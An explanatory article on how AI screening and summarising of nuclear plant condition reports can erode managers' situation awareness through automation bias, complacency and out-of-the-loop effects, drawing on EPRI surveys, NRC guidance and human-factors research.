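# Automation bias and lost situation awareness when AI filters operational information for plant decision-makers

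## How plant managers learn what is happening, and where AI enters

Managers of nuclear, chemical and other process plants see only a small part of their plant directly. They learn about the rest from written reports, trend charts, shift summaries and meetings, and other people usually decide what goes into those. Some plants now give part of that work to AI. An *AI filter* is a tool that selects, classifies, ranks or summarises operational information before a person sees it. The concern is that decision-makers will come to know less about their plant without realising it. Decision-makers here are shift managers, plant managers and members of management review groups, not the operators at the controls.

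No published study appears to have measured plant managers' awareness before and after an AI filter was introduced. The existing evidence is mostly about operators, pilots and clinicians. How much of it applies to managers depends on how they get their information.

Nuclear plants are the easiest place to see this because they have to write their problems down. Each one runs a *corrective action program* to record, classify, investigate and fix problems. Each possible problem is written up in a *condition report*. A typical US plant may take in 10,000 or more entries a year, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, a short description from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's US trade association. That is about 27 a day, ranging from a cracked sidewalk to conditions that could make operation unsafe. A high count can be a healthy sign. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)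 points out that a strong reporting culture raises the number and variety of issues. It adds that plants then need thresholds for deciding which issues get further treatment, a form of filtering that is much older than AI.

### One oil leak, from the pump to the managers

On August 27, 2022, with the reactor at full power, staff at Cooper Nuclear Station in Nebraska found oil leaking from a bearing housing cover on one of four booster pumps. These pumps supply cooling water to the system that removes the heat a reactor keeps producing after shutdown. The leak ran at three drops a minute, perhaps a fifth of a litre a day. Analysis later traced the leak to an error in a manufacturing drawing that the vendor had used for four new replacement pumps. On March 1, 2024, the plant's owner concluded that the error could cause a substantial safety hazard and notified the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission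 (NRC), which published the notification in its *Part 21* (2024).

The notification does not cover how Cooper routed the leak internally. What follows is the usual route, with Cooper's pump put through it.

A worker notices the oil and types a few sentences. The NRC wants the threshold for reporting to be low. NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the procedure its inspectors use to assess these programs, lists as a weakness a pattern of reports with too little detail for operators to make conservative decisions. A problem on a safety pump also goes straight to the control room. One plant's procedure, as summarized by the NRC, requires notifying the shift manager immediately of any concern about equipment or safety. The shift manager must judge whether the pump can still do its job, which for a slow leak roughly means whether the oil would last through the longest run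 the pump might have to make.

The worker's supervisor then checks the report for accuracy and severity. Next, the report goes to *screening*, the first review, which sets its significance, owner and follow-up. Some plants use a central committee for this, and others use coordinators in each department. EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide that the software company Nuclearn wrote for the Electric Power Research Institute, lists the decisions involved, including whether the report concerns equipment, how severe the condition is, which group owns it, how much effort the investigation should get, and whether the plant must tell the regulator. Severity usually takes the most discussion. Typically, 80 percent of reports fall in the lowest severity class, 19 percent in the middle class and 1 percent in the highest.

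The differences between those classes can be small. *KAA 688 Corrective Action Process* (2020), a procedure from the South African utility Eskom, classifies a leaking gland (the packed seal around a shaft or valve stem) as a component failure if it needs repacking, but not if it only needs tightening. The worker who sees the leak may not know which repair it needs.

Finally, a management review group of mid- to senior-level managers considers the report's severity and priority and whether it is part of a trend. The managers could leave the pump in service and have someone top up the oil, or take it out for repair. They could also ask engineering why a cover of that design leaks at all, and at Cooper the answer concerned much more than this one pump.

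### Reports that need no decision

Most of the 27 daily reports require no action from a senior manager, but a manager who skims them gets a sense of what is normal. A manager who doesn't know how many pumps at the site drip, or how much, can't easily tell whether three drops a minute is unusual.

Skimming reports also helps people notice recurring problems. In 2000, the Nuclear Energy Institute sent teams to six plants and published the results in its *Corrective Action Program Benchmarking Report*. At Millstone, people from various departments met daily to classify reports, and the visitors thought regular attendance made repeat issues and trends easy to recognise. At Calvert Cliffs, the site's managers received a list of all significant reports at their morning meeting and discussed some of them in detail. The visitors credited this practice with building awareness across the site. The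 evidence is weak because industry staff wrote the report after two-day visits to plants picked partly for their reputation, and nobody tested what the managers knew.

Managers also learn from who is worried. When the same engineer files four reports about the same system in a month, the pattern gives a manager information that no single report does. A lack of reports can be informative too. The NRC advises its inspectors that a department that finds few problems of its own may be setting its threshold for identifying them too high.

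The regulator's instructions to its own staff give some idea of how much time this kind of awareness takes. Resident inspectors are NRC employees stationed at a plant, and like managers they have to know its condition without operating it. Under NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), they should screen every item that enters the plant's program, partly to catch repetitive, long-term or latent equipment failures. The NRC allots 754 hours a year, or more than 14 hours a week, for keeping up with a single-unit site, including plant tours, control room visits and meetings. The guidance doesn't bind plant managers, and few of them could spend that much time on it.

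Even before AI, the Calvert Cliffs managers received a list of only the significant items. But the people who made that list had read the small reports, so one of them could mention at the meeting that this was the third leaking pump since spring. If software closes the small reports, nobody in the building may have read all three pump reports.

### Selection, classification and summary

An AI filter can come between the manager and the pump in three ways, and they don't carry the same risk.

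With *selection*, the manager never sees the item. EPRI's guide describes a system that handles the decisions it can make with high confidence and leaves the rest to people. Suppose a model classifies the leak as a routine equipment defect with high confidence. The system raises a work order, a mechanic replaces a seal, and the report never reaches a committee. If a sister pump starts dripping two months later, the same thing happens. Each decision may be reasonable on its own, but the managers never learn that two pumps of the same design have leaked. Their sense of what is normal also shifts, because they see only the reports the system left to people.

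With *classification*, the manager sees the item already labelled "low significance, maintenance, no operational impact". Anyone can still read the report, but the label affects how carefully they read it. The Cooper leak also shows a limit that applies to both people and software. EPRI stresses that a model has to work from what is known at the moment of decision, and the notification gives no sign that anyone knew about the drawing in August 2022. A label of "minor leak" might have been right that day, but it mattered more whether someone would still ask for an investigation. According to EPRI's inventory, the effort a plant spends on a problem sometimes doesn't match its severity because managers have seen the problem before and want it to stop. A manager can overrule a label for that reason only if the earlier cases reached them.

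With *summary*, the manager sees a shorter text. "Oil leak on booster pump D, repair scheduled" is accurate but omits that the oil came from the bearing housing cover, the detail that led towards the faulty drain path and from there to the drawing. A monthly summary is shorter still, something like "fourteen leaks, down from seventeen", and no longer mentions the pump.

A manager who doubts a label or a summary can open the original. Selection is the hardest of the three for a manager to correct, because the manager never sees the reports that were left out. A plant may combine all three, as when a model closes most reports, labels the rest and writes the morning digest. People who filter reports have combined them too, sometimes removing less. McGuire, another of the six plants in the NEI study, sent its managers a daily report with the significant items in bold, which apparently still included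 the ordinary ones.

### Terms for what can go wrong

*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening in a system, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Researchers treat these as three levels because a person can have the first without the others. A preliminary NRC finding against PSEG, a New Jersey utility, illustrates them. There were multiple indications of trouble in the lubricating oil of one emergency diesel generator (level one). PSEG did not identify and correct the source of the water getting into the oil (level two). It then decided to start planned maintenance on a second diesel, which put the plant into a second degraded condition (level three). The NRC rated the issue as having low to moderate safety significance, and it did not involve AI. The finding describes what the organisation did, so sorting it into levels of awareness is an interpretation.

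*Automation bias* is relying on an automated output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. A committee chair who used to read each report but now reads only the model's category shows automation bias, even when every category is right.

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, the sister pump leaks, no alert appears, and the manager assumes the pumps are fine. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference talk about AI in safety and regulatory review, says reviewers treat a system's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when the system is silent only because it cannot detect the problem. A *commission error* is following a wrong output despite available evidence against it, as when the tool labels the leak "housekeeping" and the committee files it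 that way even though the text on the same screen mentions a bearing on a safety pump.

*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. Stein's example is a review aid that is 95 percent accurate, whose worst failures come after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Applied to 10,000 condition reports, with one decision each, 95 percent accuracy leaves 500 wrong decisions a year. A plant that audits a handful of them each quarter is complacent in this sense, however conscientious its staff may feel. (Stein asserts the pattern rather than testing it.)

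When a task is automated, the people who used to do it become less able to notice that the automation has failed and to take over. This is called the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Suppose a software fault forces a plant to switch off the automated screening it has used for three years. The committee must sort 27 reports a day by hand again. Some members have never done it, and the others are out of practice at telling a worrying leak from an ordinary one.

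An *automation surprise* is an event in which automation does something its users did not expect and cannot immediately explain. EPRI gives an example in its argument against simple keyword rules. A rule that treats the phrase "high-pressure safety injection" as a sign of a nuclear safety problem will also flag a report that an operator arrived late to a training session about that system. Managers who found this report at the top of their safety list would be puzzled only briefly. They would need longer to explain the opposite surprise, a serious report found among the closed ones, especially if the tool was a neural network with no rule to look up.

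### How a manager differs from an operator

Most of these terms grew up around people at controls, and a manager's work differs from theirs in ways that cut in both directions.

An operator facing an alarm may have minutes to decide, while a management group can send a report back, ask for an engineer's opinion and return to it next week. The extra time ought to help. Stein, writing about regulators' reviewers, lists several protections in slow review: more than one layer of reviewers, written reasoning that others can audit, and no acute time pressure. But he also lists risks that slowness allows, including habituation over months of reliable output and diffusion of responsibility, in which each reviewer can assume that another one checked. A management review group also works from documents and in committee, but it meets far more often and handles each item much faster.

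Managers also work from second-hand information. An operator has instruments and can send someone to look at the pump, while a manager relies on what the worker wrote, after a supervisor and a screening committee have handled it. To keep its inspectors from depending on paper alone, the NRC has them tour the plant and read the control room logs several times a week, and suggests that they accompany operators on rounds to learn about undocumented deficiencies. Managers can do the same, and those who do are less affected by an AI filter. The shift manager is an exception, being close enough to the control room to hear about the leak within minutes.

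A plant manager also has to follow more topics than an operator, who watches one unit. The manager's week may include some 190 new condition reports along with staffing, budgets, an outage schedule and the regulator, so no single pump gets much attention. This is the best argument for an AI filter, but it also means the manager is unlikely to notice when the filter leaves something out.

The differences also affect how people learn from mistakes. An operator who misreads a tank level usually finds out during the same shift. At Cooper, eighteen months passed between the first drops of oil and the conclusion that the drawing error could be a substantial safety hazard. A manager who had approved such a report without scrutiny, on the advice of a model or a colleague, might have changed jobs by then.

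## AI screening of condition reports at nuclear plants

Some US nuclear plants no longer send every condition report to a screening committee. For some reports, software assigns the severity, owner and follow-up work instead. The fullest public account is still a guide that EPRI published in June 2022, but it calls for some caution because Nuclearn, the company that wrote it, sells software for coding and screening condition reports and detecting trends. A Nuclearn product announcement (2026) names Brad Fox and Jerrold Vincent as the company's founders, and the guide lists B. Fox and J. Vincent as its principal investigators. The guide advises plants to consider hiring a vendor and warns that inexperienced in-house teams will struggle. Some of its findings are unflattering to the technology, which makes it more credible, but it describes many of its own figures as anecdotal.

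### From a sentence to a decision

Developers train the model on a plant's old condition reports, usually tens of thousands. Each report contains the text a worker typed and the decisions screeners later made. Training adjusts the model until its output for an old report usually matches the screeners' decisions, so their past habits, including their mistakes, become the standard.

Screening software first converts a report's text into numbers. The simplest method counts words. In EPRI's example, a solenoid valve failed stuck open and so failed a test. "Failed" appears twice and "valve" once, which is enough to suggest an equipment problem. But counting ignores word order. A newer method gives each word a set of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Developers hide words in millions of sentences and train a model to fill the gaps. If the missing word is something in the auxiliary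 feedwater system that leaks oil, "pump", "seal" and "bearing" all fit and "dog" doesn't, so the first three end up with similar numbers. Large language models also adjust a word's numbers to the sentence around it.

A *classifier* then turns the numbers into a label with a confidence, such as "routine equipment defect, 97 percent". Usually a separate model handles each decision. If the confidence is above the plant's threshold, the label goes into the record and the report skips human screening. Otherwise, the report goes to the committee.

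Ideally, a confidence of 97 percent means that 97 of every 100 labels with that score are right. EPRI warns that confidence scores almost never meet this standard in real use. Tuning a model for maximum accuracy tends to push its scores towards 0 or 100 percent, which produces more wrong labels with scores high enough to pass the threshold. Most algorithms also don't flag a report that is unlike anything in the training data, and they may still give it a high score. EPRI therefore recommends a separate check that sends people the unfamiliar reports, which a manager could otherwise miss.

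Errors also add up across fields. If each field is 95 percent accurate and errors are independent, 86 percent of reports with three automated fields are entirely correct, compared with only 60 percent of reports with ten.

Managers may not see how uncertain the AI's classification of a report was. Most plant record systems store only a yes or no, so a report with a 70 percent chance of being an equipment reliability problem looks the same as a certain one. EPRI suggests at least marking the records that software filled in. It adds that displaying the confidence would be better but would cost more.

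### Choosing the threshold

EPRI treats the threshold as a question of cost. Let *V* be the saving from automating one report correctly, *C* the cost of automating one incorrectly, and *p* the probability that the label is right. On average, automating a report gains *pV* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. The two are equal when

*p* = *C* / (*V* + *C*)

EPRI's example uses a saving of $100 and an error cost of $2,400, which gives a break-even confidence of 2,400/2,500, or 96 percent. If 100 reports each have a confidence of exactly 96 percent, the 96 screened correctly save $9,600 and the four screened wrongly cost the same amount. At 95 percent, the saving falls to $9,500, the cost rises to $12,000, and the plant loses $2,500.

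The $100 is close to what one plant in EPRI's survey reported saving. The $2,400 is harder to defend because plants usually estimate it from direct costs, such as reclassifying the report and redoing the work, while EPRI's list of costs also includes repeat events and equipment failures. If one error in a hundred hid a defect that later cost $1 million, the average error would cost about $12,400, and the threshold would rise to 99.2 percent. EPRI advises plants to start well above the break-even point anyway, partly because one visible mistake can ruin trust in the system.

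The formula also has no term for what readers no longer learn. It counts every correctly automated report as pure gain, even though nobody on the committee has read it. The following extension is this reference's own illustration, not EPRI's. Give the lost reading a cost *a* for each automated report, whether the label is right or wrong. With EPRI's figures, the break-even point becomes

*p* = (2,400 + *a*) / 2,500

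The threshold rises from 96 to 98 percent if *a* is $50, and to 100 percent if *a* is $100. At $100, no report is worth automating, because the lost knowledge cancels the whole saving.

No one has measured *a*, and it probably varies a lot. A manager loses almost nothing by not reading about another cracked sidewalk, but may lose a good deal by not reading about the third leaking pump. The model could classify both with equal confidence. The loss per report probably also grows as a plant automates more, because a committee that still reads 80 percent of reports has a fair idea of what is normal, while one that reads 20 percent may not. That would be a reason to raise the threshold as automation spreads, whereas EPRI advises starting with a high threshold and automating more as confidence grows. But *a* could be negative if managers used the time they saved to walk around the plant.

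### Why 98 percent accuracy can mean nothing

In EPRI's survey, severity decisions split roughly 98 to 2 between ordinary and significant reports. At a plant with 20,000 reports a year, a 2 percent share would be 400 significant reports. A model that flagged nothing would be 98 percent accurate but miss all 400. Similarly, according to EPRI, pilot systems in the industry attracted interest for being 90 percent accurate on data in which one outcome occurred 88 percent of the time.

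A useful model might catch 97 percent of the significant reports, finding 388 a year and missing 12. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the ordinary reports, or 392, it makes 404 errors in total. Its accuracy is then 97.98 percent, slightly worse than that of the model that flags nothing. A manager who is offered a single accuracy figure should ask what share of the significant reports the model catches.

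The figure of 12 misses assumes that the model decides every report. With a confidence threshold, some of those reports would go to people, leaving the ones that the model mislabelled with high confidence. Human screeners miss reports too. EPRI puts their error rate at 1 to 2 percent for the most important fields, based on anecdotal experience, but it doesn't separate missed problems from false alarms, so its figures can't show whether a committee would miss more or fewer than 12.

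However, the model's misses may be more alike than those of several people with different backgrounds, because a model usually repeats a mistake whenever similar wording comes up. The 12 missed reports could all concern the same type of relay.

### Two utilities that automated screening

One utility, identified only as Utility D in an EPRI survey, described a plant with about 9,000 reports a year, where screening cost $1.01 million a year, or $112 a report. A group of five or six people met four times a week, with input from 20 to 30 others, and a management team met three times a week to review the results. The plant introduced IBM's Watson software in 2020, and staff spent two months marking key words and phrases in 750 old reports. In the pilot, the system assigned the right priority (whether the condition was adverse to quality) 82.8 percent of the time and the right severity 75.9 percent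 of the time. More training raised these figures to 96.9 and 83.1 percent, and the system got both right for 80.0 percent of reports.

If those rates held for a full year, about 1,500 reports would get the wrong severity before any human correction. The three percentages are consistent only if the two kinds of error fell on different reports, so a correct priority gave a reviewer no assurance that the severity was correct. EPRI doesn't report what share of the plant's reports were adverse to quality, so it is unclear how much better 96.9 percent is than always giving the more common answer.

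In August 2020 the group began to "grade by exception", which presumably means that it accepted the system's labels unless someone objected. The plant eliminated its pre-screening and the group's meeting, and reported that the cost of screening fell to about $13 a report. People were still involved, since EPRI's account refers to a future date when the group disbands. But five or six people no longer met four times a week to review the same reports, a practice that NEI's visitors to Millstone had credited with exposing repeat problems. EPRI's account of Utility D covers cost and accuracy but not whether anyone there became worse at noticing repeat problems.

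*Utility G* was more cautious. It handles about 20,000 reports a year and built its own system. From fall 2019 to summer 2021, the software only made recommendations, and people still screened every report. (Elsewhere in the guide, EPRI gives this period as about one year.) The utility then let about 10 percent of reports bypass the committee, and later about 20 percent, or some 4,000 a year (11 a day). It reported 100 percent accuracy on severity for the reports that bypassed the committee and wanted to automate more.

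EPRI doesn't say how many of the automated reports anyone checked. Even if reviewers had checked 300 and found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1 percent, or 40 reports a year.

Utility G's automated reports skipped the committee but still went to management review. Managers had previously checked the committee's judgment, but now they might be the first people to question a report's severity. EPRI warns that a management group in this position may see more wrong entries and have to send more reports back.

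The utility also automated all of its trend coding in mid-2019. Trend codes are tags that let a plant count, for example, how many problems involved poor procedures. An early version gave each report its five most probable codes, a setting the developers chose by testing what users preferred. Any trend chart built on those codes depends on the software's classification, even for reports that a committee read in full. This may not make the charts much less accurate, since EPRI says human coders can get more than 25 percent of trend codes wrong.

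Utility E's in-house pilot reached about 79 percent accuracy on test data, which was too low to automate anything. Three of the eight utilities in the survey supplied no information, so its findings about the industry are based on the other five.

### Checking the system after it goes live

EPRI found that none of the surveyed utilities monitored its screening system as it would other core software, and saw no specific quality control methods at any of them. The survey's entry for *Utility A* partly contradicts this, because it describes monitoring of a related system that determines whether an equipment failure counts under a federal maintenance rule. At most of the plants, people still reviewed nearly all of the software's output, which provided some check on it. The lack of monitoring matters more at plants where people no longer review the output.

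Models get worse because plants change. A department may change its name from "Mechanical Maintenance B" to "Valve Maintenance One", a new phone app may lead workers to write shorter descriptions, or management may decide that a certain defect now counts as adverse to quality. Human screeners can adapt to such changes after a short briefing, but a model keeps applying the old pattern until someone retrains it.

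Once people stop screening a class of report, they also stop producing new decisions for retraining the model on that class. If the plant instead trains the next version on the model's own labels, the model becomes more confident in its errors. EPRI's remedy is to have people keep screening a sample of the automated reports.

Cost is a weak reason not to monitor an automated screening system. EPRI estimates that basic monitoring costs about $8,500 a year, compared with roughly $520,000 to build the system. Even so, the guide suggests omitting monitoring as one way to save money if other safeguards are in place, and later lists neglecting it as a common mistake.

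### What plants use in 2025 and 2026

AI use at nuclear plants has grown a great deal since that survey, but there is little public information about screening. ScottMadden's *AI in Nuclear Operations*, an article by a consultancy that advises plants on adopting AI, draws on research into more than 60 deployments at more than 10 US operators, including a survey completed in February 2026. The deployments include uses in corrective action. About 60 percent of the deployments are in active use without any quantified operating benefit. The article encourages plants to let reports bypass people, but doesn't give the number that do. It argues that the important question is whether every condition report still needs to reach the committee.

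The utility Xcel has developed its own machine-learning models to identify and screen adverse conditions, according to NEI. Nuclearn says it works with at least 65 US partners, many of them conventional plants, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese news report citing *IEEE Spectrum*. That figure covers all of the company's products. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk*, a page on a copy of its website, bases its estimate of time saved on 40 reports a day, 15 minutes to screen each, and software handling half of them. This would save five hours a day, or about 1,800 hours a year.

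The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory has developed MIRACLE (Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries), a tool that classifies reports and can also group them by topic without predefined labels, using a statistical method that looks for recurring themes across documents. *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024) extends MIRACLE's methods to the whole process of planning and carrying out plant work. It estimates that screening costs $1.53 million per reactor a year and that AI could save $0.88 million of this. The estimated saving across the whole process is $14.5 million, more than half of it from planning. The researchers reached these figures by breaking the process into steps, estimating the staff time for each, and working out which steps AI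 could take over. ScottMadden helped to validate the time estimates.

The same study rates classification as close to ready for use. AI document review would save the most, about $4 million per reactor a year, and summarisation would save more than $2.7 million, so plants have a strong financial reason to move from labelling reports to condensing and checking them. However, the team considered the methods for reviewing and generating text not yet fully developed or validated. The researchers also had trouble with prompt sensitivity, meaning that the wording of the instructions can change the label a language model gives. In later work, *Informing Plant Asset Reliability and Availability Through AI-Driven Analysis of Operator Logs*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2026) used AI to track equipment availability from control room operators' logs.

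Language-model summaries reached the US fleet at scale in August 2026. After a six-month pilot, the California company Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available to all plants that belong to three industry bodies. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum* as reporting that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. How much managers use these tools is not public.

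NIVA answers questions in plain language and cites the source records. It also searches *operating experience*, the industry's accounts of past events at its plants, by meaning rather than by keyword. Atomic Canyon's announcement doesn't mention screening a plant's own condition reports, so NIVA doesn't take reports away from managers as Utility G's system did from its committee. But it still selects and summarises information. Managers can use the citations to check the events behind an answer, but the citations don't reveal events that the search missed or help with questions that managers didn't think to ask. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making operating decisions for a very long time, according to IT之家. That may well be right, but NIVA can still influence those decisions by selecting which events managers read about.

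Other products come closer to a manager's daily briefing. ScottMadden describes performance tools in which machine learning finds trends in staff observations and a language model uses free-text notes to identify the behaviours behind them. A manager could then receive coaching suggestions before going into the field. In July 2026, Nuclearn launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with operator logs, condition reports and work history to help staff tell nuisance alarms from real ones. The company says the product is in use at several plants and has brought significant improvements, but gives no figures. A related system from Argonne National Laboratory, still at the research stage, uses a language model to explain equipment faults to operators. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a test in which the system diagnosed and explained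 a faulty sensor at a test facility for reactor components.

Regulators have concentrated on uses of AI other than screening condition reports. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) covers an international exercise on AI for real-time plant monitoring. The NRC is rewriting the AI strategy for its own staff, and FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* quotes its chief AI officer as hoping that technical reviewers will find relevant information faster. The reviewers who check a plant's paperwork may therefore soon be reading AI-filtered information too.

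### The case for filtering

Even without AI, managers don't get a complete or consistent picture. NEI says the review of an entry can vary with the reviewer's experience and familiarity with the issue, and EPRI says different people do make different decisions about identical reports. A difference between two months' severity figures may therefore partly reflect a change of screeners. Accident investigations have also found serious failures in purely human screening. A model applies the same standard all week and screens reports almost instantly, so an urgent one needn't wait for the next meeting.

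Ahmad Al Rashdan, who leads the work on MIRACLE, told Reuters Events in *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* that the system had outperformed people "every time" in tests. The article gives no details of the tests, such as how the correct answers were decided. If the original screeners' decisions count as correct, a model can match the screeners but can't beat them. Showing that it is better requires someone to judge the reports again without knowing which labels came from people.

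Plants can also use the time saved to improve safety. EPRI says that some plants will keep the total effort the same and spend more of it on the most serious reports. A management group that discusses five reports properly may understand its plant better than one that skims 27. Management decides whether this happens, and could instead use the saving to cut staff. Utility D's stated aim was to cut the total cost of screening by 85 percent.

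Trend detection is the best argument that AI screening can help awareness. With AI, plants can apply trend codes to years of old reports, which EPRI says used to cost too much. Three workers on different shifts, months apart, might describe the same fault as a weeping seal, a drip and oil on the floor. A committee could easily miss the connection, especially if its members had changed. Software that groups reports by meaning could find it, even among reports that nobody had read, and show a manager the three leaks as one problem. The groups would have to be narrow enough to separate one pump design from other equipment that leaks oil, and a manager would still have to investigate the result.

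## Theories of how filtered information reduces awareness

Researchers developed most theories of automation and awareness by studying pilots and control-room operators. Each theory describes a different way that people who receive processed information can end up knowing less than those who processed it. Some fit managers closely, but others depend on conditions that managers rarely face, such as watching a display for hours while nothing happens.

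### Knowledge that comes from doing the work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines process plants where designers automate control but keep an operator for abnormal conditions. The designers automate what they can and leave the operator the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator must also watch the automation and take over when it fails, but people learn to do that mainly by running the process themselves, which they no longer do.

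Operators who rely on automation lose long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people build through use and feedback and recall more easily the more often they use it. They also lose their grasp of the plant's current state, which consists more of the predictions and decisions they have already worked out from raw readings than of the readings themselves. This grasp takes time to build, so operators on manual control might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automation hasn't had that time and must decide on minimal information.

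For a manager, the equivalent is knowing which systems have had trouble lately, which probably takes weeks of reports to learn. A manager who gets a call at night about a failing booster pump can use that knowledge if they saw the reports of earlier leaks. If software closed those reports before the manager saw them, the manager starts with only what the caller says.

The theory also predicts a delay before awareness declines. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Similarly, a manager who spent fifteen years on screening committees could fill many of the gaps in an AI digest from experience, but a successor who has only read digests could not. A one-year pilot with experienced staff might therefore find no harm even if the theory is right.

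Bainbridge says little about managers directly, but she notes that calling a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor who hasn't kept up the relevant knowledge can't take over either. But she also concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. So her theory predicts more trouble for a shift manager, or for any manager in an emergency, than for a management review group, which has more time.

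She also warns that automatic control can *camouflage* a failure. A controller that corrects each deviation keeps the readings steady while the fault gets worse, and no trend appears until the fault is beyond control. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, a 1997 article for process-safety engineers. The autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the crew didn't realise how serious the problem was. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

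Something similar could happen if software sends every leaking pump straight to maintenance. Each prompt repair removes the symptom that might have made a manager ask why these pumps leak. Unlike the 747's crew, the plant has a written record of every repair, so someone who looks for a trend can still find it.

### From judging to agreeing

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, is the researcher most closely associated with situation awareness. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, her slides for a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, she attributes the out-of-the-loop problem to poorer vigilance and monitoring, changed feedback, and a shift from active to passive processing.

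*Vigilance* is the theory that fits managers least well. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Managers read reports in short sessions, so that limit has little bearing on them. Her remark that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are is more relevant. It concerns plants that made operators log readings to keep them attentive, but a manager could also sign off a list of 25 automated classifications every morning without taking them in.

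Automation that comes between a person and the process changes the *feedback* the person gets. If a worker's report of a leak is reduced to a severity label, the manager no longer sees the worker's wording or name, or any irritation that this is the third time. The manager may still learn that a pump leaked (the first level of awareness) but have less information for working out what the leak means or what might happen next.

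In *active processing* a person works out an answer, while in *passive processing* they are given one. Someone who has to set the severity of an oil leak must think about what the oil does, how long it will last and what depends on the pump, whereas someone who sees the label "low" only has to agree. Kaber and Endsley describe a passive information processor as someone who observes what another person or a computer does and accepts or rejects it. They consider people ill-suited to this role because it doesn't build the understanding people need when they have to step in.

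Bainbridge speculated that people might learn less about the plant from a display so clear that they don't have to think about it, because memory research suggested that people remember information better when they have had to process its meaning. Her speculation would apply equally to a very good summary.

But most plant managers were passive information processors long before AI, because they read the screening committee's judgments of the reports rather than the reports themselves. This part of the theory therefore predicts that committee members will lose the most awareness. Managers are affected less directly, by losing colleagues who have read the reports. For a manager who only saw a monthly summary, it may make little difference whether a person or a model wrote it. No published study seems to have compared these groups.

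### Why people check reliable tools less

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered a different explanation, based on how people divide their attention. Earlier researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that the two overlap.

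In one model, a person has several tasks competing for attention, including checking an automated aid that is usually right. The aid's record, together with workload and personal disposition, makes the person less inclined to check it. The person then either stops opening the underlying information or looks at it without taking it in. Usually nothing goes wrong and the other tasks benefit, so the person checks even less. If the person discovers that the aid has made an error, they trust it less and check it more, at least for a while.

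That correction can work slowly. Suppose software mislabels 1 percent of reports, and a manager reads ten automated reports a week in full and recognises every error in them. She'll find one about every ten weeks. After a quiet winter, she cuts back to two reports a week and finds about one error a year. If the error rate then triples, perhaps because workers have started describing problems differently, she'll wait about 17 weeks on average to see an error, compared with just over three if she still read ten reports a week.

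The manager in this example checks less because each week she has another reason to spend the time elsewhere, not because she is lazy. Checking less also makes her less likely to discover that she should check more. Managers seem prone to this pattern because they have many duties and get slow feedback. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effects in experts as well as novices, so expertise did not prevent them.

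Checking less isn't always a mistake, however. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would. Even an ideal observer will miss some failures, because they have other things to look at. To judge a manager by this standard, a plant has to know how often its filter is wrong and what consequences its errors have. EPRI's survey showed that utilities were doing very little to find this out.

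In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, though many researchers use "automation bias" for both. An AI filter can make either error, by mislabeling a report or by leaving it out. A missing report is harder to catch because nothing prompts a manager to look for it.

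### Surprises that come from the plant

*Automation Surprises*, a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, sets out the theory of automation surprise. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a 1998 report for NASA by Woods and Sarter, describes the usual sequence. What the crew expects the autopilot to do starts to differ from what it is set to do, for instance because of a wrong entry or an automatic mode change. The displays indicate this only weakly, and the crew usually doesn't notice. They find out when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

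Woods and Sarter found that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users do not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

An AI filter can easily meet all three conditions. It closes reports without anyone asking it to at the time, managers have only a rough idea of which reports it closes, and a closed report doesn't produce an alert. The theory predicts that managers will discover an error through the equipment rather than through the filter. For example, a pump fails a test, someone searches its history, and the managers learn that workers had reported it five times. The problem usually develops over months rather than seconds, so people have more chances to notice it by other means, but the managers' understanding of the plant also has more time to become inaccurate.

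One pilot in the NASA report complained that "unless you stare at it, changes can creep in". The same could happen when a vendor retrains a screening model and it starts closing a type of report it used to pass to people.

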